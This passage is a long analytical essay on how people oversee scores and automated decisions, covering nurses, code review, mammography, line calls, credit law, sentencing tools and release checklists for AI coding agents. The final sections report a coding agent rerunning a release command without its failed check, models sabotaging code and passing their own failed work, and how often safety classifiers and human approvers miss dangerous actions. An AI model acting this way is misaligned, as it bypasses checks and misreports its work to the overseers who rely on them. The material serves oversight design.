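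Misses can correlate because some errors are hard for everyone to see. Suppose one error in ten is hard, and each checker misses 55% of the hard errors and 5% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall. But even if the checkers never communicate, the share that both miss is

0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0325

or about 3%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25.

A reviewer who sees the first score is likely to be even less independent. Someone who sees a total of 6 may look through the readings for anything that seems out of place. They could miss a pulse of 112 wrongly given 1 point, because it looks much like a pulse of 110, which does get 1 point. Someone who scores the patient again from the readings alone has to look up the band for 112. Seeing a first answer may also explain why sleep experts agreed much more closely when they corrected a program's labels than when they worked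 from scratch.

Scoring blind removes this influence, but it takes more time and does not make the hard errors easier to catch. To catch those, the second checker needs different information or a different method. The hotline workers had different information, as do nurses who watch a patient as well as record the vital signs.

### What nurses notice beyond the vital signs

Nurses often worry about a patient before the vital signs change, for example because the patient has become paler or seems slightly less alert than usual. The review *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* found 37 signs and symptoms behind such worry, though all the evidence came from looking back at past cases.

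In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) tested how accurate this worry is. Nurses on four hospital units at the Mayo Clinic rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and whenever it changed. The nurses identified 492 possible cases of deterioration. Three reviewers examined each case without knowing the nurse's rating, and in 380 cases (77%) at least two agreed that the patient had been getting worse. Nurses with more than a year's experience were right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for newer nurses.

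The reviewers examined only cases that nurses had picked out, so the 77% excludes patients who got worse without worrying anyone. The ratings also predicted transfers to intensive care very well (AUC 0.92), but a worried nurse usually calls a doctor, and that call may lead to the transfer.

Nurses' ratings of how worried they are about a patient vary. When a nurse and a charge nurse separately rated the same patient, their ratings were identical in 70% of cases. They agreed 93% of the time on whether a patient was deteriorating at all, but few patients on these units were, so agreement would be high even by chance.

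The Belgian study *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024) compared nurses' impressions of 313 patients in a hospital with the scores that the bedside monitor calculated using NEWS, the predecessor of NEWS2. Nurses rated nine signs, such as lethargy, a change in skin colour and a staring gaze. Within 24 hours, ten patients had died, needed an emergency resuscitation call or gone unexpectedly to intensive care.

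The monitor's score had reached its alarm level of 5 for three of the ten events, and the nurses' ratings had reached their own alarm level for nine. The nurses' ratings also raised 22 false alarms, compared with about 8 for the monitor. Ten events are too few to measure the difference precisely, and the study's researchers had developed the nurses' nine-item scale themselves. The scale shows that a hospital can turn some of what nurses notice into a structured instrument, but a nurse may be worried by something that is not among the nine signs.

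In *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients*, Sebat, Sebat and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for simple observations that need no equipment, including cold skin, jaundice and laboured breathing. Eight of them together predicted death within 24 hours with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for NEWS. But a rapid response team had already gone to all of these patients, and 93% had a NEWS of at least 5. The researchers also tested the eight-item formula on the same patients they had fitted it to, which probably makes it look better than it is.

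*Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* found that clinicians' judgement predicted admission to intensive care within 24 hours better than any of the early warning scores, but predicted death within 24 hours worse than all but one of them. The first comparison may unfairly favour clinicians, because they help to decide who goes to intensive care.

A machine can also use nurses' worry without asking them to rate it. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more in the record. A program called CONCERN detects this pattern and shows the patient's doctors and nurses a green, yellow or red icon. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals to have the icon or not. Across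 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the icon, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more common.

Part of the fall in deaths may come from how the researchers counted them. The analysis stopped at a patient's first serious event, so it did not count deaths in intensive care after an unplanned transfer. More patients with the icon had such transfers, so more of their deaths may have gone uncounted. If most of the benefit is real, though, it depends on nurses continuing to watch their patients. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says that the system would not work without the nurses' decisions and expertise. A hospital that replaced many of the nurses' checks with sensors could lose the signal that CONCERN relies on.

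### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests check whether new code gives the right results, but a person who reads the code may notice other problems. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two methods in its *Research Update* (2025). An AI agent attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none was ready for the project to use.

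Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests for the new code, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The developers' tests could in principle have caught the faulty function, but they did not cover documentation or formatting. (A language model could rate the documentation, with the usual faults of model graders.)

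The sample was tiny, and the reviewers were not maintainers, the developers who normally decide which changes a project accepts. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger comparison in which four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written for three projects, along with 47 changes written by people that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know who had written which change.

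They accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such decisions can vary. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. It didn't adjust the models' success rates on the automatic tests, because the human changes pass all of those tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below the test success rates. Without the adjustment, the gap would have been 35 points.

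Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. The maintainers rejected some for style and others because they broke another part of the project or did not properly solve the problem. The review was only partly blind, because METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed automatic tests. This may have made them less likely to look for functional errors, in which case the true gap would be larger.

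The gap may also be smaller in practice. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would usually revise a change after criticism. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models are much stronger.

Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular solution, so a different but correct solution may fail. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at failed attempts at 27 tasks and found an acceptable attempt at only one task.

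### Mammograms and line calls

Even before AI, two radiologists often read each mammogram in breast cancer screening. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether a program could take over part of this work. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the analysis included 105,915 women, about half screened with the program and half with the usual two readings. The program sorted mammograms into those needing one radiologist and those needing two, and helped the radiologists find cancers. In earlier results, reported in ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), the program reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

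The full results appeared in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, studied interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after screening missed them. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI program and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cancers compared with 93. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the program was not meaningfully worse.

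Screening with the program found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. These percentages and the numbers of interval cancers imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the program and 262 without it.

If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening round, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found in the next round or never have caused harm. Even so, the program saved the radiologists much time without an increase in missed cancers. The trial tested the program's sorting of mammograms and its help with reading them only in combination, so it does not show how much each contributed.

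Since 2006, professional tennis players have been able to challenge a line call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, show where the ball landed. Umpires make their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so it cannot influence them in the way a visible first score influences a reviewer, but they know that a challenge may publicly overturn their call.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied 698 tennis matches, some played when Hawk-Eye was already recording but players could not yet challenge calls. They found that review changed which mistakes umpires made. For balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, the share wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, while for balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the share wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points.

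Umpires seem to have avoided wrong out calls, probably because the rules make them more awkward to correct. A wrong out call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue about that too. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, a successful challenge usually just gives the point to the other player.

Almog and colleagues also report the number of mistakes per 100 calls on balls landing within 100 mm of the line, without adjusting for differences between matches.

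| | Out balls called in | In balls called out | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With review, first calls | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| With review, after corrections | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

After adjustment, the umpires' first calls were slightly more accurate once a machine could correct them, though the difference could be due to chance. But for serves landing within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. The tournaments did not adopt review at random, and when the researchers compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without it, the shift towards calling balls in was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

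Hawk-Eye had recorded where each ball landed, but about 72% of the umpires' mistakes on these close balls still went uncorrected, because a call could be corrected only if a player challenged it. Players were allowed two or three unsuccessful challenges per set and very rarely used them all. For most of the mistakes, they presumably did not notice or were not sure enough to risk a challenge.

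## Who answers for a score that a machine computed?

Someone who is refused a loan because of a credit score may not know whom to challenge. The company that computed the score can say that the bank made the decision, and the bank can say that it doesn't know how the company computed the score. European judges have had to decide who must give the customer an answer, and under European law that can depend on whether a person or a machine did the scoring.

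### When a credit score is itself a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to disclose the items and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

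The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that computing a loan applicant's score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

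The judges worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. The bank would have to explain its decision but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information. Such a company may compute the score automatically only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, the person must be able to contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

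If a SCHUFA employee had worked out the same score from a printed table, this part of the GDPR would presumably not have applied. Researchers who study prediction don't distinguish between a clerk with a table and a computer, but European law can treat them differently even when the score and the refusal are the same.

The ruling also depends on what lenders do with the score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it was not obvious that a SCHUFA score is a decision, and the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how banks behave. The CJEU did not say how often a lender must follow a score for it to count as decisive. The American bail judges discussed earlier overrode more than half of the algorithm's recommendations to detain, so a score that lenders treated that way would probably not qualify. A score that lenders follow for nearly every application probably would, even if a loan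 officer signs the letter.

### What the customer can ask

The next dispute was over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). One Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not properly explained the check, and another then asked the CJEU what a proper explanation would contain.

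According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could make sense of it. One suitable method is to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

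Such an explanation is easy to give for a simple points score. A nurse could tell the patient in the NEWS2 example that a pulse of 110 instead of 112 would have lowered the total from 7 to 6. It is much harder when a language model has rated an essay. The model can generate a plausible reason, but to find out what would have changed the rating, someone has to alter the essay and run the model again, probably several times, since a model does not always give the same essay the same rating.

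### A secret formula in a Wisconsin court

In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court dealt differently with a secret scoring rule in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, and he scored high on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

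Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the developer kept the weights secret. The Supreme Court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as how often the police had arrested him, and could argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. He could therefore check the item ratings but not the combination rule, so he would have had no way to find out if the program had added up correct answers wrongly.

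In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but limited how they may use them. The scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, including that the weights are secret and that nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin. In a separate opinion, Abrahamson agreed with the result but stressed that judges must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

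Most of these limits would make as much sense for a scale that a probation officer adds up by hand. A paper scale can also lack local validation, and its publisher can keep the weights secret. The outcome of the case depended on how the judge used the score, so who computed it mattered much less than it did in Germany.

The Wisconsin approach relies heavily on what judges say about their own reasoning. The sentencing judge said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the state Supreme Court accepted this. The judge may have been right, but people cannot easily tell how much a number has influenced them. In research on bail, an algorithm's recommendations changed decisions in borderline cases. The written warnings may not help much, because a judge who learns that the weights are secret still does not know how far to discount the score.

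### The duty to provide an overseer

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the other end, by requiring human oversight before anything goes wrong. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in credit, employment, education and law enforcement. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to:

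- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much (the Act uses the term "automation bias");
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

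None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for most stand-alone systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it a few days beforehand. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A risk tool that a public authority installed in 2025 and never redesigned could therefore run until August 2030 without complying with Article 14.

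A tablet that only adds up NEWS2 points is probably outside the AI Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that just follows rules written entirely by people. The SCHUFA ruling has no such exception, because the GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data, however simple.

Article 14 requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The experiments support this concern, since some students in the life-support simulation missed the program's error even with the right readings open. Telling them about automation bias might have made them more careful, but a hospital or bank can cancel that benefit by giving its staff 20 seconds per case.

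### Which kinds of accountability reduce errors

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people check a machine more carefully when they have to answer for the result. They used a simulated flight task like the one in their earlier work with students. They held separate groups of students accountable for overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their response time, or how well they kept the aircraft on target. Another group was not accountable for anything in particular.

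Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors from automation bias, but the other kinds of accountability did not reduce these errors. That makes sense, because checking a gauge takes time, and someone accountable for speed has a reason to skip the check. A hospital that records how quickly nurses clear alerts, but not whether they were right to clear them, may therefore encourage the errors it wants to avoid.

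The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. In the 1998 simulator study with the false engine fire, Mosier and colleagues also varied how accountable the pilots were, but this made no significant difference to their performance. How accountable the pilots felt did matter. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* likewise reports that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

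This could mean that a sense of responsibility makes people check. But careful people may both feel more responsible and check more, in which case telling a careless person that they are accountable would change little. Pilots may also already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instructions add nothing. The difference matters for oversight rules, because a rule cannot make someone feel responsible, even if it makes them sign a form. Computer aids may also weaken people's sense of responsibility for a decision, as Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*.

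An organisation also has to choose between process accountability, in which people justify how they reached a decision, and outcome accountability, in which they answer for the result. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock describe laboratory research that favours process, but they also point out its blind spots. Few of these studies concern automation. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes that most research on accountability is about people dealing with other people.

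Whether it is better to hold people accountable for their process or for their outcomes seems to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability when each piece of information counted separately, as the signs in NEWS2 do. The advantage disappeared when the meaning of one fact depended on another. The researchers explain that having to justify the process helps people work out how much each fact should count, but does not help them judge a case by its resemblance to earlier ones. Even the benefit on simple tasks is uncertain, since *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2023) found no effect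 on either.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) points out that most of these experiments used stable tasks in which good methods reliably lead to good results. That study instead followed more than a thousand people forecasting world events in a ten-month tournament. Those who had to answer for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who had to answer for their methods, and the gap grew over time.

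Forecasters in a tournament make many predictions, so good and bad luck tend to even out. Accountability for a single outcome is much less fair. Suppose a judge releases 50 defendants, each with a 5% chance of committing a serious offence, and their behaviour is independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

or 92%, even if releasing every one of them was the right decision. A judge who expects the blame for that one case has a reason to detain low-risk people. It is fairer to hold people accountable for their record over many cases. For a single case, it makes more sense to ask whether they checked the facts and followed the rules.

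### The same decision from a person and from a machine

People who receive a decision also care who made it. In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon compared reactions to identical personnel decisions attributed to either a manager or an algorithm. In four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and a field experiment with 1,654, people rated the algorithm's decisions as less fair. They thought the algorithm reduced employees to numbers and ignored qualities or circumstances that a person would have considered.

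Whether people consider an algorithm as fair as a human seems to depend on the task. Min Kyung Lee found in 2018 that people considered an algorithm as fair as a manager for assigning and scheduling work, but less fair for hiring and evaluating staff. If this applies to structured instruments, few patients will mind a tablet adding up their points, but students may well object to a program judging their arguments.

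*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, suggests that organisations can narrow the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine decisions. Participants generally considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that people could understand. In some comparisons, an AI judge with these features seemed as fair as a human judge without them. Participants preferred human judges mainly because they expected human judges to be more accurate and thorough.

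That expectation is often wrong for forecasts, as it was for the counsellors who predicted students' grades in Minnesota. A procedure can therefore seem fairer because a person takes part, even if that person does not make it more accurate. These experiments measure how fair a decision seems, usually to people reading about an invented case, not whether it is fair.

An organisation may also escape some blame by using a machine. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, told people about a company whose hiring discriminated against women. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company legally liable, even though the women lost the same jobs in both cases and the company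 had chosen the algorithm.

### Blame without control

If people blame the machine less, some of the blame may fall on whoever is working with it. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, a human operator who had only limited control over an accident absorbs the blame for it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

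One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that attention to those mistakes hid the automation's part in causing them. Edmond Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2020 study of invented accidents in cars controlled jointly by a person and a machine. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the machine less.

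Someone who has to approve a score can easily end up vouching for something they cannot check. A probation officer who signs a report containing a COMPAS score cannot check the secret weights any more than Loomis could, yet readers may take the signature to mean that a professional has checked the score.

Ben Green makes a broader case against such arrangements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After reviewing 41 policies, he concludes that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as recognizing when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it only then. The policies may do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and shifts responsibility from the officials who chose it to the staff who use it. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using it is appropriate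 and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. He also wants the public to be able to review that case.

The main reply is that removing the named person could make matters worse. Someone who must answer for accuracy has a reason to check, as the students in the 2000 experiment did. People can also appeal to a named person and tell them about a fact that the score left out. OQ had difficulty because SCHUFA and the lender could each send her to the other.

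Both benefits depend on the named person having the authority to change a score and the time to check it. An appeal to someone who cannot change the result is of little use, as disabled people in Arkansas found when their nurses could no longer add hours of care. Someone who signs 200 scores in an eight-hour day has 144 seconds for each. That is enough to recalculate an early warning score, but far too little to review the old documents behind a Static-99R, which estimates the risk of sexual reoffending.

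Even when there is enough time, people have little reason to keep checking a good program's scores. If the program makes one error in every 1,000 scores and each check takes two minutes, a person who catches every error will spend about 33 hours to find each one. Few people will keep that up just because their name is on the form. Green's demand for evidence is therefore reasonable, and it is compatible with naming a responsible person.

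It would be fairer to hold people responsible for the steps they control. A nurse can answer for counting breaths correctly, but not for a wrong number in the scoring table. When Vitalpac gave patients scores that were too low, the manufacturer had to correct the software and the hospitals had to find the patients who might be at risk. Someone senior should also answer for choosing the instrument and its cut-off, because a nurse or probation officer can't correct a bad choice of either by checking a case more carefully.

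## How should scoring be divided between AI agents and their overseers?

An AI agent that writes software can also test it, fill in the release checklist and deploy the new version. One system could then do all five scoring steps, from collecting the data to acting on the result. The overseer, the person responsible for checking, correcting or stopping the agent, might see only the final score. Researchers have tested some ways of dividing these steps between agents and people. For the untested ways, the best evidence comes from hospitals, prisons and cockpits, where the work is different.

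### Ten items before a release

Suppose an AI agent changes the payment page of an online shop. Before customers see the new version, a person or an automated system has to score ten checklist items, 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| | Item | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The automatic tests pass | Fact |
| 2 | The tests ran on the exact version that will go out | Fact |
| 3 | The code contains no passwords or access keys | Fact |
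| 4 | The outside software it uses has no known serious security flaw | Fact |
| 5 | The change alters only the files named in the request | Fact |
| 6 | A trial run restored the old version within ten minutes | Fact |
| 7 | The change does what the request asked for | Judgement |
| 8 | The tests cover the likely ways it could fail | Judgement |
| 9 | The documentation is correct and clear | Judgement |
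| 10 | The release plan would limit the harm from a failure | Judgement |

The change is ready only if the total is 10. With a threshold of 9, a change that published the shop's password would pass if it met the other nine items. But requiring a 10 can also block good changes. If raters wrongly fail each item 2% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will block a flawless change about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). People who often see good changes blocked have a reason to start marking items as passed without checking them.

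One reasonable division of the work is below, with the source of the evidence for each part.

| Step | Who should do it | Evidence from AI systems | Evidence carried over from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the data | Tools whose records the agent cannot edit | An incident with a coding agent | Benefit offices |
| Rate items 1–6 | Software | No direct comparison | Prisons and hospitals |
| Rate items 7–10 | A second model, with a person rescoring some changes | Tests of model graders | Courts |
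| Add up the ratings and apply the threshold | Software | No direct comparison | Hospitals |
| Decide on the release | Software for routine changes, the overseer for risky ones | Approval of coding agents' requests | Cockpits |
| Grant exceptions | The overseer, openly and with a reason | Mistakes about what users had permitted | Courts and child protection |

### Facts should come from tools

Having software score items 1 to 6 follows the example of Minnesota's prisons, where a computer's scores predicted reoffending better than the caseworkers' scores did. But an agent with broad permissions may be able to change the tests or their results, whereas prisoners cannot edit the records that Minnesota's computer uses. Such an agent would be more like Colombia's municipalities, which could change the answers used to calculate the poverty score.

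Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case where a release command failed a preliminary check and the company's coding agent ran it again without the check. Testing tools should therefore report directly to the checklist, and the agent should have no permission to alter their reports.

In New South Wales, the computer could find data in the prison database for only six of the ten items on a risk scale. Missing data should be less of a problem for software, because testing tools record almost everything they do. The harder problem is that each tool measures something narrow. Item 1 is weak evidence about a change if the tests are poor, and when experienced developers reviewed AI-written code that had passed its tests, they found roughly half of it not good enough to accept. Item 8 therefore covers the quality of the tests themselves.

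A missing answer should count as a no. When a nurse skips an item on an early warning chart, it adds no points, so the patient looks healthier. On the release checklist, a skipped item scores 0 and blocks the change. Automatic checks also sometimes fail to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop the company's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on those chats from May 2025 until April 2026.

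### Why the agent should not be the only rater

An agent that misunderstands a request will write the wrong change, and the same misunderstanding will lead it to answer yes to item 7. Its scoring errors would then correlate almost perfectly with its mistakes in writing the change. Models also tend to pass their own failed work, even on items that a simple program can check. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe frontier models that sabotaged code or mislabelled things while working as agents. Case studies cannot show how common such behaviour is, but a checklist that only the agent fills in would offer little protection against it.

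In an experiment, forensic experts gave higher or lower scores depending on which side of a court case they thought had hired them. This is weaker evidence about AI agents, which have no client to please. An agent's training may have rewarded finishing tasks, which could bias its ratings in a similar way, but the experiment did not test this.

A second model can rate items 7 to 10, as models already do when they grade answers against a rubric. It should see the request, the change and the item, but not the agent's explanation of why the change is fine. Anthropic applied this principle in Claude Code's "auto mode", where a classifier model decides whether the agent may carry out an action and sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. When Anthropic also showed it the agent's messages and command results, the classifier became worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the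 user wanted. Anthropic added both at once, so the agent's explanations may not have caused the decline.

This classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

The agent's own ratings are still useful. An agent that works through the checklist may notice a missing test and write it. If the second model disagrees with the agent about an item, the overseer knows to check that item.

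### Adding up and making exceptions

The main reason to have software compute the total is that it can block the release of a change with only 9 of its 10 ticks. Hospital studies also favour letting software do the addition, but this finding matters less here because counting ten ticks is much easier than scoring vital signs, and most nurses who got a total wrong had looked up the wrong points rather than added them incorrectly.

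A change that scores 9 should sometimes go out anyway. If the payment page is down and the repair is ready except for its documentation, waiting would only cost the shop money. The agent may ask for an exception, but the overseer should be the one to grant it, and item 9 should stay at 0 with the reason written beside it. Without an open way to make exceptions, people may change the answer instead, as some child-protection workers did. The overseer should also be free to stop a change that scores 10, just as a nurse's concern overrides a low early warning score.

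In research on bail, most judges did worse than the algorithm, which suggests that people often choose exceptions badly. Overseers of software may do better, because they can open the payment page and see that it is down, while the judges had to forecast how strangers would behave. The effects of a bad software release also tend to show up sooner than those of a bad bail decision. A company that records its exceptions can check whether they fail more often than similar changes that scored 10.

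The exception should name the item and the exact change, and it should apply only to the release it was granted for. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as permitted by the user. For example, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history.

### What happens when people approve everything

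The simplest way to keep a person in charge is to have the agent ask before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, compared with 93% in the company's earlier article. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run that command, because only the displayed text had changed. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply the following results.

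| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 937 of them, or 89.0%. Using both would have caught 943, or 89.6%. The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

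The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Developers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default. It also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But a model graded the harm, and users who chose the classifier may have been doing different work.

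Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. They may think harder about plans or may have more preferences about them, so the figure does not show that they would spot a dangerous plan. Still, it fits the hospital finding that people respond to a specific question asked when there is something to decide.

An overseer's time is therefore better spent on a few important releases than on every command. The company could let software release routine changes that score 10, and decide in advance which kinds of change need human review, such as any that handle payments or delete customer data. Even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

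Pilots have trusted a false fire warning and shut down a healthy engine, so an overseer may not catch a bad release just by being there. The comparison is probably too pessimistic for a planned release, because the overseer can take an hour to check it and restore the old version afterwards. It fits better when the payment page is down and there is pressure to restore it quickly.

### When output outgrows the reviewers

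In June 2025, the head of technology at a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes each completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there and 196,212 changes between January 2024 and April 2026. The company roughly met its target after ten months. By then, it had labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

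The company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32% / 11%). The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before.

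The share of changes that undid an earlier one stayed about the same, which is some reassurance that quality did not collapse. Perhaps many of the missing comments would have prevented few problems. But He and colleagues point out that such measures miss many defects, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain. The company also gave its engineers unlimited use of AI tools, so other companies may see a slower rise in output and less pressure on reviewers.

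### Naming one agent to look after safety

When several agents share the work on a change, each can treat the safety of the whole as another agent's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis.

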